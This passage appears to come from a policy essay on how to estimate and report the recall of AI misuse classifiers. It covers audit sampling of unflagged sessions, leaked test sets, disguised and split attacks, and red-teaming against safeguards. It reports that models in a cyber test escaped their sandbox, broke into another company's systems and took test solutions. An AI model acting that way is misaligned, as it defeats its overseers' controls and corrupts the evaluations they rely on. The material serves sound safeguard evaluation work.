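Suppose that in the worst cell of the example, attackers complete 60 of 100 projects with the unguarded model and 30 with a weaker one. A classifier with 28% recall would reduce completions to about 52 if a flag permanently cut an attacker off from the stronger model. With the same recall, completions might fall only to 58 if attackers could reword the blocked request and continue.

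NIST's draft recommends that any stand-in task be at least as easy as causing the real harm. A red team's failure at the stand-in is then stronger evidence about the real harm than its success would be. The same applies to the simple tasks in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.

### Auditing sessions that nobody flagged

Constructed cases can't show how much misuse a classifier misses in actual traffic. NIST's draft recommends checking misuse detection systems periodically, and one way to do this is to review sessions the classifier didn't flag. Simple random sampling is very inefficient when misuse is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, reviewing 10,000 random sessions finds one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. The yield is even lower among unflagged sessions, because the classifier has already flagged the misuse it can detect.

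An auditor can do better by dividing unflagged sessions into groups, called strata, by how suspicious they look, and reviewing more of the suspicious ones. The sample then contains too much misuse, so the auditor has to weight each stratum back to its true size. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ sessions and the auditor finds $m_h$ harmful ones in a random sample of $n_h$, the estimated number of misses is

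$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\frac{m_h}{n_h}, \qquad \hat R=\frac{C}{C+\hat M},$$

where $C$ is the number of flagged sessions that reviewers confirmed as harmful and $\hat R$ is the estimated recall.

In an invented month with a million sessions, the classifier flags 1,000 and reviewers confirm 60 as harmful.

| Unflagged sessions | Total | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With some warning sign | 9,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 30 |
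| With none | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 60/90, or 67%, but a single harmful session in the second sample would have represented 495 and cut the estimate to about 10%. Finding none in 2,000 is compatible with up to about 1,485 harmful sessions in that stratum, which would put recall near 4%. To lower that limit to 30, the auditor would have to review about 99,000 sessions without finding a harmful one. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than four years of work.

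Audits can therefore be good at finding misuse that looks somewhat suspicious, but they are poor at ruling out misuse that doesn't. They are still better than reviewing only the sessions a probe picked out, which leaves out the second stratum entirely. Some of the warning signs should come from outside the classifier, such as a victim's report or a link to a banned account. To find projects split across sessions, the auditor should sample accounts instead of sessions.

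There is also a cost to users, since nearly all the conversations that auditors read will be innocent.

### Leaks, labels and adaptive attackers

Sealed tests can leak. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal cyber test escaped their isolated environment, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and obtained test solutions. The solutions were for a capability test, but classifier cases stored on a machine the models can reach would be exposed in the same way.

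Scores reveal information about the sealed cases more slowly. If a developer tested 20 classifiers on the same 200 cases, each classifier with a true recall of 80% and errors unrelated to the others', the best would score about 85% by chance. Outsiders can reduce both problems by limiting the number of runs and replacing part of the set each time. The remaining cases would keep successive results comparable, but would become less useful over time.

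Disguised cases are instead difficult to label because the text may not show their purpose. Brown and colleagues cite people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models for cover letters and interview answers. A single cover letter may not show that the applicant is an impostor. A tester who constructs such a case knows its purpose and can label it accordingly, but someone labelling real traffic doesn't have that knowledge. Alfano and colleagues' labelling procedure left a chunk of conversation unlabelled when different answers to its policy questions led to different verdicts. This happened to 80 of 16,989 user requests from deployment, about nine times the rate in the synthetic data. The numbers are small here, but a developer should publish them and recalculate recall as if every unlabelled case were a missed attack.

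Publishing recall for each cell would help attackers much less than publishing working examples of attacks that get through, since attackers were already disguising and splitting their work in 2025. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant outsiders and a redacted version with the public. CSIS similarly recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for an audit, without instructions for misuse. The developer can keep examples of successful attacks private until it has fixed the weakness.

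A fixed test can't stand in for an opponent who adapts. Shade received no feedback from the probe in the replay, so it had no chance to work around the probe. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hypothetical scheme that comes closer to testing against such an opponent. Red-teamers try to get a representative set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots how many they achieve against the time they spend. A second model converts that effort into an estimate of risk. The red-teamers continue after release, and the developer has to respond before the estimate crosses a limit set in advance.

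Their example covers only novices with less than $30,000, which probably excludes the people behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. It also depends on experts' guesses about how much effort would deter attackers. But it measures the effort needed to break a safeguard, which the eight cells do not. The cells are more useful between rounds of red teaming, when a developer wants to know whether an update has made anything worse and why. The developer can then add each new jailbreak to the test as another technique to hold out.

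### What to print beside a recall figure

In its draft, NIST asks developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and to document each red team's expertise, resources, access and time. The table lists the further details that a recall figure for a misuse classifier needs, along with what Anthropic published for Fable 5 on ExploitBench.

| What to print | Fable 5 on ExploitBench |
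|---|---|
| Unit, number of cases and number of independent groups | 407 of 410 episodes flagged, on 41 flaws |
| Recall in each of the eight cells, with intervals | One cell: stated, whole, known |
| False-positive rate at the same threshold, on ordinary traffic and on twins | Under 5% of all sessions flagged in early data; no twins |
| Who wrote and labelled the cases, and under which policy | Lee and Brumley wrote the tasks, and a program checks the exploits |
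| What the classifier's training and tuning had used, and which groups stayed out | Not published |
| Cases dropped, unlabelled or unscored | Not published |
| Harmful projects completed with safeguards on, off, and with a weaker model | Results with safeguards off; none for sessions handed to Opus 4.8 |
| Effort and success of people trying to evade the same version | Separate tests, several of them on Opus 4.8 |
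| Estimated misses in real traffic, with a range | Not published |
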